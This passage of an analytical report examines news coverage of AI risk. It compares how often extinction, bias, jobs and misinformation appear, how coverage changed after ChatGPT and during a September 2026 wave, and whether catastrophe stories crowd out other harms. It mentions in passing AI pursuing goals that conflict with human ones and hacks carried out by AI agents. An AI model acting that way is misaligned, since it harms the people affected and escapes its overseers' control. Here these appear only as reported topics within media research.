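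One study directly measures news coverage of existential risk in 2024, but it doesn't show how that coverage changed over time. Allaham and colleagues found the subject in 6.7% of North American and 9.0% of European articles about AI's harms, with each figure covering the whole period from January 2022 to October 2024. Either a brief surge in mid-2023 or steady coverage throughout could produce these percentages. The easiest way to find out whether the 2023 rise lasted would be to break the researchers' data down by month, which is presumably possible.

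### The wave of September 2026

Extinction became a leading news story again in the second week of September 2026. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 9 September 2026) describes an online panic that began when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in an X post viewed more than 110 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios noted that Hinton, Musk and other well-known figures had been giving similar estimates for years.

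Commentators soon began to write about the coverage itself. In *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, Kurtz (2026) described a "flood" of doomsday stories on 13 September. Two days later, in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) called the subject the "consensus top story" on the evening news of three American networks. Bonilla was writing for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French critic Prévost (2026) described another great moment of media panic. The public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to what it called a "feverish debate". In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in The Irish Times, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage gave readers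 too few answers.

On 24 September the technology writer Karl Bode looked back on several weeks of this coverage in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026). He accused the press of telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. That is unfair to at least the Axios article, which reported researchers' estimates of a future danger and explained how uncertain they were. Bode placed Coxon's appearance on Fox News at the "tail end" of the news cycle, which suggests that the most intense period lasted two or three weeks.

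These writers disagree about politics and about AI, so their agreement that there was a great deal of coverage is some evidence that there was. The evidence is weaker because they all took up the subject feeling that there was too much coverage, or too much of the wrong kind. The only hard number, 110 million views, measures attention to a single post, not how many articles newspapers published.

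A keyword count of news about catastrophic AI risk would also include many articles that criticise the focus on it. In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Articles of this kind became more numerous as coverage of catastrophic risk grew.

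To find out whether the 2026 wave of coverage was bigger than the 2023 wave, someone would have to run the same search for extinction and loss of control across the same outlets in both years. They would also have to record weekly totals for the matching articles and for all AI articles, to compare both volume and share. Television would need a separate count, perhaps from the archive that the Tow Center used in 2023.

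### How to read a spike

Even an accurate count can mislead readers who look only at its peak. In the invented example below, three groups of newspapers each publish 20 articles about AI extinction in the first week and 200 in the second.

| Week | One story, widely reprinted | Lasting new level | Separate events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 25 | 150 | 40 |
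| 4 | 20 | 140 | 180 |
| 5 | 20 | 145 | 45 |
| 6 | 20 | 140 | 160 |

"Coverage rose tenfold" would be true of all three groups, but only the second has made extinction a regular subject.

Reprinting is common because many news sites carry agency articles. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), a story of 11 September that recalled the 2023 extinction statement, appeared on the Canadian site Digital Journal, and any other subscriber could have used it too. Opinion pieces are also reprinted. Graham's *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), which criticised the networks' "panic", appeared on the Fox News website on 18 September. The next day a local radio station, WFMD, put the column on its own site with Fox News as the author (Fox News, 2026). A program that looks for duplicates by author and date would count two articles. Reprints should count in a measure of how visible the subject of extinction was, because each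 one gives more people a chance to read the story, but the column should count only once in a measure of how many journalists chose to write about the subject.

To tell whether coverage settled at a higher level, researchers have to leave out the peak and compare ordinary weeks before and after it. By that measure, coverage of generative AI stayed higher at least until 2025. The same comparison can't be made for coverage of extinction risk because there are no weekly figures for 2023 or 2026.

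Separate events can look like a lasting rise if articles are counted over periods that are too long. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came within ten weeks in 2023. A monthly chart would combine Hinton's departure with the first two days of coverage of the statement in one high bar for May, and put most articles about the statement in June. A series' label can also hide the events behind its peaks. Shen named one series "misinformation", but most of the articles she read from its peaks were about government policy, including the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders.

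The 2026 wave also seems to have had several causes. Prévost mentions a hacking story alongside Coxon's warning, and Bode thinks a series of hacks by AI agents prompted Coxon to speak out. In November, *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, by the Belgian journalist Walraven (2026), listed an insider's prediction of an apocalypse, then calls from chief executives to slow the AI race, and then their visit to the White House. Each event gave journalists a new reason to mention extinction. If the number of extinction articles dropped back to its August level between these events, the press was following them, but if it stayed high, extinction had become part of routine AI coverage.

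## Did AI news become more alarmed after ChatGPT?

AI coverage on popular English-language news sites became more alarmed after ChatGPT. A larger share of articles used language about danger, and sentences that mentioned danger were about twice as likely as before to present AI as its source. But the number of worrying articles grew mainly because AI coverage as a whole grew. The evidence from other languages is more limited, and two research teams studying Chile reached nearly opposite conclusions.

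The most detailed evidence comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release.

### How a program finds danger in a sentence

The team labeled the semantic frames with a program called LOME, which also marks the roles that other parts of the sentence play. In a sentence about artists warning against the use of AI-generated images, for example, the artists are the speaker in the Warning frame and the use of the images is the topic. The program assigned 420,155 labels to the sentences that mentioned AI, or between eight and nine per sentence.

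Two of the 19 danger frames are easy to confuse. "Being at risk" applies when a sentence names who is in danger, as in "teenagers are at risk". "Risky situation" applies when a sentence names the danger, as in "chatbots are dangerous", even if it doesn't mention a victim.

A danger label means only that a sentence mentions both AI and danger. In about 48% of the Risky situation cases, AI was part of the dangerous situation or of another role in the frame. In the rest, the danger could be something else, such as the bad loans a bank hopes to avoid by using AI. The program also skipped sentences that referred to AI only as "it", so it would have missed a sentence such as "it could kill us all".

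### More articles, or more alarming ones?

Ryazanov and colleagues write in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but their article counts show an increase of a little over six times. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of these articles rose more than sevenfold.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles a month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 times |
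| Share with a danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 times |
| Danger articles a month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 times |

Readers came across more danger articles mostly because there was more AI news. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 danger articles a month after the release. The higher share added the other 60, or 18% of the total increase. If the share had risen but the volume had not, danger articles would have gone from 50 a month to only 59.

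Some of the rise in the share may also have little to do with alarm. Articles mentioned AI an average of 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8. The program also assigned more labels per article, about 73 instead of 62, so a typical article had more chances to include a danger word. This alone would have raised the share of danger articles from 37.7% to about 43% if danger words were scattered at random, or to about 40% with a rough allowance for their clustering in certain articles.

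Article length can't explain everything, because danger frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, an increase of about a quarter. Three frames account for nearly all of the increase. The share of Warning tripled, while that of Risky situation grew 1.87-fold and that of Being at risk 1.39-fold. The share of Predicament, which mostly records the word "problem", fell by 39%. The combined share of the other 15 frames, which include Attack, Killing, Theft and Weapon, rose by only about 7%.

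So AI news came to feature more people warning about risk, rather than more weapons and killings. The frame for statements, which covers quotations and reported speech, also grew from 2.5% of labels to 3.5%, and the frame for leaders, such as chief executives and politicians, grew from 0.6% to 1.1%. Journalists were quoting more people, and in spring 2023 many of the most prominent people in AI were issuing warnings.

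Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that coverage became more cautious and "even alarmist". Their frame counts aren't enough to support "alarmist", because the word implies exaggeration and counting frames can't show whether a warning was exaggerated.

### What was the danger?

The clearest change appeared when two of the researchers read 400 randomly chosen sentences that mentioned danger, 200 from each half of the year. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other found 31% and 67.5%.

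Before ChatGPT, sentences presented AI as reducing risk almost as often as causing it. Each coder gave AI a positive role in just over a quarter of the earlier sentences, mostly as a tool for reducing some other risk. Afterwards, that share fell to 17.5% for one coder and 14.5% for the other. The coders agreed on about four in five sentences, and the change is much too large to be explained by their disagreements. However, they would often have known which period a sentence came from, since many of the later ones must have mentioned ChatGPT.

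This finding suggests a bigger change than the automatic count does. Danger frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of labels, while the proportion of danger sentences that blamed AI roughly doubled. Multiplied together, these increases suggest that language presenting AI itself as dangerous became about two and a half times as common, relative to everything else in these sentences. The estimate is rough because it applies results from a few hundred sentences to thousands. The increase in the volume of coverage is still the larger factor.

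The coders also sorted the sentences that blamed AI by the kind of danger. Each cell gives the first coder's count and then the second's, out of 200 sentences.

| Danger from AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Broad or unspecified | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Existential, such as extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Crime, illegal activity and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
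| Total | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to worries about fraud and abuse. Deepfakes had been in the news all year, but ChatGPT made it easier to cheat in exams and to write convincing scam emails. They also noticed reports of new kinds of harm, including damage to people's mental health from talking to chatbots.

In their table, fraud accounts for a smaller part of the increase. Mentions of crime and cheating grew quickly from a low base, but they account for only 8 of the 58 additional sentences that the first coder found and 12 of the second coder's 73. Sentences that mention "the risks of AI" or "the dangers of AI" without specifying them account for 30 and 29. The growth of the Risky situation frame, which doesn't require a victim, fits the same pattern.

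Existential risk was the second most common kind of danger in both periods. It fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that blamed AI, but rose from about 11% to 17% of all danger sentences. Danger language was also becoming more common, so talk of extinction and similar dangers seems to have roughly doubled as a share of AI language, from about 0.2% to a little under 0.4%.

That conflicts with two other results from the same corpus: the share of articles about AGI and the share of catastrophe language both stayed flat. The frames may explain part of the conflict. The program could well label a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI" as a risky situation rather than a catastrophe because it contains the word "risk", while the human coders would recognise it as existential. But the samples are small, so the first coder's rise from 23 sentences to 33 could easily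 be chance, and the second coder's rise from 21 to 35 is borderline. The number of existential sentences certainly rose a great deal, but it is less certain that they became a larger share of AI news.

The coders may also have undercounted warnings about human extinction. A report on Hinton's departure from Google might say that he had warned of the dangers of AI, and explain two sentences later that he meant human extinction. A coder who saw only the first sentence would have to classify it as unspecified danger.

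### Did Chilean news become more critical or more optimistic?

*Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) found a change in the opposite direction, which its subtitle describes as "From concern to optimism". The study used 1,466 articles from six national news outlets, including Bio Bio Chile, La Tercera and CNN Chile. The articles begin between 2000 and 2014, depending on the outlet, and run to October 2024. All of them had "inteligencia artificial" or "IA" in the headline.

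The researchers split the articles at 1 January 2023 and ran a topic model on each part. They named the topics by reading typical articles. They then measured the emotions in each period's three largest topics by counting words from a list that links Spanish words to eight emotions.

| Size of topic | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | AI and human identity: more joy, surprise and anticipation | Generative AI and the limits of knowledge: more sadness, anger and surprise |
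| Second | Laws to control AI's risks: more fear and trust | Faster medical research: more joy |
| Third | Replacement of workers: more fear and trust | Progress without criticism: more trust |

The evidence that coverage grew more optimistic is mainly in the second and third rows. Articles about legislation and jobs, in which fear was prominent, gave way to articles about new drugs, earlier diagnosis and successful uses of AI in transport and schools. Bucchi and colleagues argue that Chilean journalists were settling on a shared view of AI as inevitable and beneficial, and that critics were losing their place in the debate. They note that Chileans increasingly saw AI as an opportunity in surveys.

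The largest topic moved the other way. Before 2023 its tone was positive, with stories about prize-winning art and the discovery of new human species in the fossil record. From 2023 it was the most negative of the three, with stories about Italy and the electronics company Samsung banning ChatGPT over security concerns. It and medical research made up 77% of the later articles, and as the larger of the two it must have accounted for at least 38%. The most optimistic topic, progress without criticism, and six others made up the remaining 23%.

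The emotion scores are also weaker evidence of change than they appear, because "more fear" in the table means more than in the other large topics of the same period. If fear had become equally common in all three later topics, none would stand out, even if the overall level had not changed. Comparing the two periods, Bucchi and colleagues report that fear varied less between topics and anger became stronger and more uneven.

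The emotions are also not always about AI. The researchers suspect that anger and disgust scored fairly high in the medical topic because the articles mentioned degenerative diseases. Stories about AI systems that predicted devastating earthquakes may have had a similar effect in the gloomy topic. The study gives good reason to think that Chilean journalists wrote relatively less about laws and jobs and more about medicine, but much weaker reason to think that they became less worried about AI.

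The title of an earlier study of the same country, *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. The study analysed 6,784 articles published in four Chilean newspapers from 2008 to 2023 and found 30 topics, whose proportions had stayed fairly steady since 2015. The main exception was generative AI, which grew in 2023. Business and technology dominated throughout.

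To look for criticism, the researchers searched for words related to eight issues, including privacy, discrimination, disinformation and the environment. These issues came up rarely, but more often in recent years. Mentions of disinformation rose sharply in 2023 and peaked in July, when the Chilean government was setting up a commission on the subject. Many of the environmental mentions came from articles that presented AI as a way to fight climate change, so they were not criticism. AI coverage was also growing so fast that most subjects would have come up more often.

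The eight issues did not include extinction or loss of control, so the search could not have detected a rise in catastrophic warnings. The topic model did identify a group of articles about robots, with headlines such as "Robots will never surpass humans" and "Who's afraid of AI". Some of these articles criticised catastrophic views of AI.

Bucchi and colleagues think they found more change because they covered more outlets and searched only headlines. That is plausible, but the two teams also measured different things. Valderrama Barragán and colleagues counted particular criticisms, while Bucchi and colleagues measured the emotional language of whole topics. Criticism about privacy could grow from almost nothing while medical success stories grew much faster. The two studies agree on jobs. The earlier team found that automation's share of AI news had been falling since 2019, and in the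 later study the replacement of workers was no longer among the three largest topics after 2022.

### Leading newspapers before and after the release

Coverage in some leading American newspapers was already critical before ChatGPT. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, just before the period Ryazanov and colleagues studied. In The New York Times, 43% of the articles emphasised AI's drawbacks and 38% its benefits. In The Washington Post, the figures were 50% and 29%. Only The Wall Street Journal's coverage leaned clearly towards benefits.

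Most of this criticism did not express alarm. The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. About 10% mentioned crime, war or security, only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and just a few mentioned threats to humanity's existence. One Washington Post writer worried that people might have "spawned something we cannot govern", but far more articles expressed disappointment that AI had not lived up to its promises.

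A measure of tone can miss a change in what newspapers criticize about AI. A newspaper that called AI clumsy in 2022 and dangerously powerful in 2023 might get the same negative score in both years.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their research, journalists were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but did not simply promote them. All three newspapers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability".

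They compare this coverage to a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and journalists take part in the story they are telling. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and the university gives these comparisons as examples of existential fear. So this fear also appeared outside the English-language press. Some of the comparisons may have come directly from the May 2023 extinction statement, which mentions nuclear war.

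The period includes 30 months before ChatGPT and ten months after it. But the summary describes recurring themes and gives no figures for either part, so it doesn't show whether alarm rose or fell. Magalhães criticizes journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he argues served the interests of large technology companies. He says they should have given more space to people who called for resistance.

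### Why the studies disagree

The English-language and Chilean studies differ most obviously in language and country. Bucchi and colleagues argue that Chilean coverage is less like North American and European coverage than like East Asian coverage, which emphasises innovation and shared progress. Some of the contrast may have little to do with AI, because *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that North American news is also more negative about other subjects. Researchers also know much less about coverage in languages other than English. *The coverage of AI in the news media*, a review of 55 articles published between 2020 and 2025, found that the English-speaking world dominates the field.

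But nobody has applied the same method to the English and Chilean articles, so it's impossible to say how much of the disagreement comes from language. The English articles also come from more than one country and culture. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 18 sites, five based in India, five in Britain and eight in the United States, but they report danger only for all 18 combined.

The choice of outlets affects the result even within that study. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories, came from before ChatGPT. The Indian sites increased their coverage roughly tenfold, while BuzzFeed's only tripled. The later articles therefore come from a different mix of sites. If the sites that expanded most already ran a higher share of danger articles, the overall share would have risen even if no site's own share had changed. If they ran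 a lower share, the overall figure would understate any rise within individual sites. Comparing each site's earlier and later articles would settle this, though Fox News has almost no earlier articles to compare.

Two studies of the same articles can reach opposite results if they use different units of analysis. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles about AI in medicine one year and 100 the next. Two of the articles in the first year include a doctor's warning about AI, and 30 do in the second. A topic model would show that a hopeful subject had grown. A program that labels sentences would show that the share of articles with warnings had risen from 10% to 30%. Both results would be correct, and something like this could have happened in Chile.

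Another difference comes from the headline searches. Bucchi and colleagues searched for "inteligencia artificial" or "IA", so they would have missed an article whose headline named only ChatGPT. On most of the English-language sites, between half and three quarters of the later AI articles mentioned ChatGPT. If many Chilean headlines used only the product's name, the search would have left out some of the stories most closely tied to the release, including stories about cheating and fraud. The Chilean "before" period also goes back as far as 2000, while the English one covers only six months.

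Some of the apparent disagreement arises because coverage can become more alarmed and still be mostly about something other than danger. In their review of earlier research, Vicsek and colleagues mention a study by Karanouh, who argued that positive coverage still dominated after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the findings of Ryazanov and colleagues. Even after the release, 55% of the AI articles in their corpus had no danger frame in any sentence that named AI.

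A direct comparison with Chile would not be hard, because Bucchi and colleagues have published their data. Two Spanish-speaking coders could take 200 danger sentences from each period and judge AI's role in them, as Ryazanov and colleagues did.

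## How much AI risk news is about catastrophe rather than bias, jobs or misinformation?

Catastrophe makes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. In the largest study with a separate category for it, about one in fourteen of the articles that report some harm from AI mention existential risk. Jobs and the economy come up more than three times as often. But figures that seem to describe the same thing range from under 3% to about a quarter, depending heavily on what researchers count as catastrophe and what total they divide by.

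### Extinction compared with other harms

The one-in-fourteen figure comes from the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers January 2022 to October 2024. They collected 42,853 English-language articles with AI-related keywords and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 32,439 that described any effect of AI, good or bad. The model then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, producing 47,731 statements of harm from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these statements into about thirty categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the full set.

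The team also grouped the categories into broader families. Societal risks, which include job losses, political manipulation and damage to journalism, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%, cognitive risks such as over-reliance on chatbots in 14.2%, content safety risks in 8.3%, existential risks in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.86%. An article counts once in every family it mentions, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The team gives no article figures for six other families because GPT-4o was worse at recognising them. One of these covers false statements that chatbots make by accident, so the study has no complete figure for misinformation.

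The societal risk group combines six categories and the existential risk group has only one, so it is fairer to compare single categories. Doing so also allows a check of the software's results against those of the human coders.

| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles, sorted by GPT-4o | Statements in the sample of 1,060, sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and jobs | 25.3% | 140 |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 100 |
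| Privacy | 13.6% | 72 |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 37 |
| Existential | 7.2% | 38 |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 18 |

The columns have different units, but the proportions should be similar. In both, jobs come up about three and a half times as often as existential risk, and deception about two and a half times as often. The columns differ on the environment and discrimination. Existential risk is about four times as common as environmental harm in the software's count, but only about twice as common in the two people's count. The software also found nearly twice as many articles that mention discrimination as mention existential risk, while the people found the two subjects equally common.

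Chance could explain some of both differences, because the hand-sorted samples are small. Some of the difference for bias probably comes from mislabelling. If 13.0% of the articles mention discrimination, at least 2,121 statements must carry that label, or 4.4% of the total, whereas the people sorting by hand gave it to 3.5%. So we can safely say that the press wrote much more about AI and jobs than about AI and extinction, but not that it wrote much more about bias than extinction.

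### What 7.24% is a share of

Existential risk appears in 7.24% of 16,312 articles, or about 1,181. The same articles produce smaller percentages with other denominators.

| Denominator | Number | Existential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that report a harm | 16,312 | 1,181 | 7.2% |
| Articles that report any effect of AI | 32,439 | 1,181 | 3.6% |
| All AI articles collected | 42,853 | 1,181 | 2.8% |
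| Statements of harm | 47,731 | 1,647 | 3.5% |

About one in 36 articles in the AI news collection mentioned existential risk. The true share may be slightly higher, because the search keywords included "virtual reality" and "weapons system" and must have brought in some articles that had little to do with AI. It may also be lower, because a quarter of GPT-4o's existential risk labels were wrong when the researchers tested it.

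The 1,181 articles are also not all about existential risk, because a passing mention was enough to count. Articles that mention any harm contain an average of 2.9 statements of harm, and those that mention existential risk contain an average of 1.4 statements about it. If the articles that mention existential risk are otherwise typical, about half of their statements of harm are about something else. Many of these articles probably list several dangers, as the pause letter does.

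These outlets published more than the 1,181 articles counted, because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they found. If the rest were similar, the outlets ran around 4,500 articles mentioning existential risk in 34 months.

The average also represents the world unevenly. Two thirds of the AI articles came from the United States, Britain and India, and none came from Latin America. Existential risk was most common in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at 9.0%, and least common in African ones, which had the highest share of societal risks. The researchers rank existential risk fourth among the six risk families in Europe, but by their own percentages it is fifth, behind content safety at 11.5%.

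They conclude that existential risk is a small but not insignificant part of AI coverage, and that there is little sign of the press giving in to doomsday rhetoric. That is a fair description of average coverage, but it doesn't show how the subject was covered in a particular month or on a front page.

### How category boundaries move the figure

The same three researchers, Allaham and colleagues, seem to have found something very different in their six-country study. Of the 7,983 American articles that reported a harm, 1,604 (about 20%) covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", 1,616 covered discrimination and toxicity, and 1,560 covered misinformation. If "AI system safety" means the danger of losing control of AI, American newspapers covered it about as often as bias or misinformation.

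The label covers much more than that. The MIT AI Risk Repository divides the category into several parts:

- AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones
- AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm
- AI that fails to work reliably
- AI whose decisions nobody can explain
- the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient

Only the first two are clearly about catastrophe.

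The 27-country study provides a rough way to estimate how many articles in the category are about existential risk. It draws on the same news database as the six-country study, covers the same months and uses nearly the same keywords. If existential risk appeared in 6.7% of the six-country study's American articles, as it did in the 27-country study's North American ones, that would be about 535 articles. They would make up at most a third of the category, and the rest would be about unreliable or unexplainable software and similar matters.

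The safety category is also too narrow in some respects. Weapons that cause mass harm fall under malicious use, together with malware. The race between AI developers, which the pause letter blamed for the danger, counts as a socioeconomic harm. Loss of human control over decisions falls under human-computer interaction, together with unhealthy attachment to chatbots. An article about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, or about laboratories cutting corners to beat a rival, might therefore not be counted under safety.

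The 27-country study has similar problems on a smaller scale. One of its examples of a societal risk is that AI might create financial mechanisms too complex for anyone to understand, so that people lose control of the financial system. The researchers classify this as an economic risk, although it is also a loss of control and might well be catastrophic.

A broader definition of catastrophe raises the figure, but it stays well below 20%. In the hand-sorted sample, 38 of 1,060 statements (3.6%) were about existential risk. Another 12 were about violence and extremism, a category that includes weapons development and warfare, and 15 were about authoritarian governments. Counting all of these as catastrophic gives 65 statements, or 6.1%. That count is generous, since some of the statements concern a single violent chatbot or a single surveillance programme.

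The highest figure comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, whose two readers examined sentences from after ChatGPT's release that blamed AI for a danger, and classed about a quarter of them as existential. The sample may have favoured extinction because it was built by searching for words such as "risk", "threat" and "warning". People who talk about extinction use these words often, but an article about hiring software that rejects women can describe the harm without them. The sentences also came from the six months that included the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. At the other extreme, Ouchchy and colleagues, who searched for words about ethics, did not find extinction among their ten most common issues.

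### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

Critics of the extinction warnings often argue that attention is limited, so every story about the end of humanity leaves less room for harms that are already happening. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a ghost story in June 2023 and said they were hijacking attention. An editorial in Nature the same month argued that the warnings hindered regulation of present harms. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, said they diverted money and lawmakers' time.

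If extinction stories displaced coverage of other AI risks, articles about bias, jobs or fraud should have become rarer when extinction stories surged, or at least grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. They did not become rarer. In the Swedish press, articles about short-term risks grew faster than articles about long-term ones from January 2023. In Chile, mentions of disinformation peaked in July 2023. On the English-language sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, existential risk, crime and job losses each made up a larger share of the sentences about danger after ChatGPT than before. The share in which AI protected against the danger or had nothing to do with it shrank.

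The number of articles about catastrophe also limits how much other coverage they could have displaced. If all 1,181 of them in the 27-country study had covered discrimination instead, the share of articles mentioning discrimination would have risen from 13.0% to at most 20.2%. The real difference would be smaller, because some of them must have mentioned discrimination already.

Extinction stories could displace plenty of AI news that wasn't about harm, since 62% of the 42,853 AI articles reported none. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found that most AI coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic subject. An editor who needs space for an extinction story can drop a story about a product launch more easily than an investigation. Coverage in leading American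 newspapers was more critical, but Vicsek and colleagues found before ChatGPT that even there journalists stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future.

The extinction debate may still have crowded out coverage of other risks. AI coverage grew so fast in 2023 that almost every AI subject gained articles, and nobody knows how many more stories about bias there would have been without that debate. The critics also worry mainly about how prominent stories are and what politicians hear, which article counts don't measure. A few very prominent stories could matter more than their share of coverage would suggest.

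Google searches give some evidence of attention outside the news in 2023. One comparison covered 14 search topics connected with present harms, which included algorithmic bias, copyright, five prominent critics and five organisations. Eleven of them attracted more interest after the extinction debate took off that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the debate. The exceptions were autonomous weapons, the Alan Turing Institute and Emily Bender, for whom interest fell very slightly.

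A simple statistical model of the same searches is meant to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a topic's popularity normally varies), interest in copyright is estimated to fall by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1. Interest in Bender is estimated to rise by 0.4 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. For the other ten topics, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

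These estimates are weak evidence. The model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives interest in both existential risk and the other topics, but a single open letter or Senate hearing could easily do so. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. Bender had become one of the best-known opponents of the extinction warnings, so people who looked her up may have been following the quarrel rather than reading about data theft or bias. The same objection applies to Twitter, where she, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained followers faster during or just after the debate.

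Funding and policy did not shift away from present harms either, at least at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change in priorities might not have shown by then. The Bletchley summit fits the critics' argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

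The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally presume it false that one worry about AI distracts from another, because one tends to strengthen the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments that found no such distraction among readers. But readers can worry about two risks at once more easily than a reporter can cover both in limited time, so the experiments don't settle whether coverage of one risk displaced coverage of another.

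Crowding out may be more of a problem for subjects unrelated to AI. In July 2023 four AI researchers argued in the magazine Noema that making extinction by AI a priority would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* compared how often more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI and climate change from January 2025 to June 2026. AI stayed at around 10% of coverage, while climate change was barely mentioned, even during a European heatwave.

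The two trends may be unrelated. If anything pushed climate change out of the news, it was AI coverage as a whole, because catastrophic risk can hardly have been the main cause. If it made up 2.8% of AI news in those months, as in the 27-country study, it appeared in about 0.3% of all articles.

### Has the share changed from year to year?

Like the regional figures, the 7.24% could come from steady coverage or from a surge in 2023. This invented example shows both.

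| Year | Articles that report a harm | Existential, steady share | Existential, surge in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,312 | 95 (7.2%) | 39 (3.0%) |
| 2023 | 7,000 | 507 (7.2%) | 840 (12.0%) |
| 2024 | 8,000 | 579 (7.2%) | 302 (3.8%) |
| Total | 16,312 | 1,181 (7.2%) | 1,181 (7.2%) |

In the last column, existential risk's share of harm stories quadruples and then falls most of the way back, yet the total is the same.

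No study seems to have published yearly shares of news coverage for existential risk alongside those for bias, jobs and misinformation. The closest is the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share over time and finds that some rose, some fell and some rose only temporarily.

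The reports come from an OECD monitor that records incidents, in which AI has caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. This makes the monitor useful for tracking deepfakes or data leaks, which happen at a particular time and place, but much less suitable for extinction, which has not happened. A scientist's warning that AI might kill everyone is a news story, but it is not an incident and probably not a hazard.

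By the OECD's accounts of its monitor, reports of actual harm have not grown faster than AI news as a whole. The monitor's page, *AIM*, says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the OECD's team instead described the rate as stable while the number of incidents rose.

In another collection, the AI Incident Database, reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, according to TIME. The categories that grew were also present harms. Reports about people's interactions with chatbots rose, including cases of psychosis linked to ChatGPT, and reports of scams and other malicious uses had grown eightfold since 2022. If something drew attention away from bias that year, it was more likely fraud and mental illness than extinction.

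Impressions of the long-term trend can quickly go out of date. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that the public had moved on from existential risk to using AI for work, school and children's parties. That may well have been true at the time, although the Centre offered no count of articles. Less than six months later, extinction was leading the evening news in the United States. A single figure for catastrophe's share of 2026 coverage would hide the difference between the quiet spring and the September wave.

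## Do elite papers, tabloids, trade press and partisan outlets cover catastrophic risk differently?

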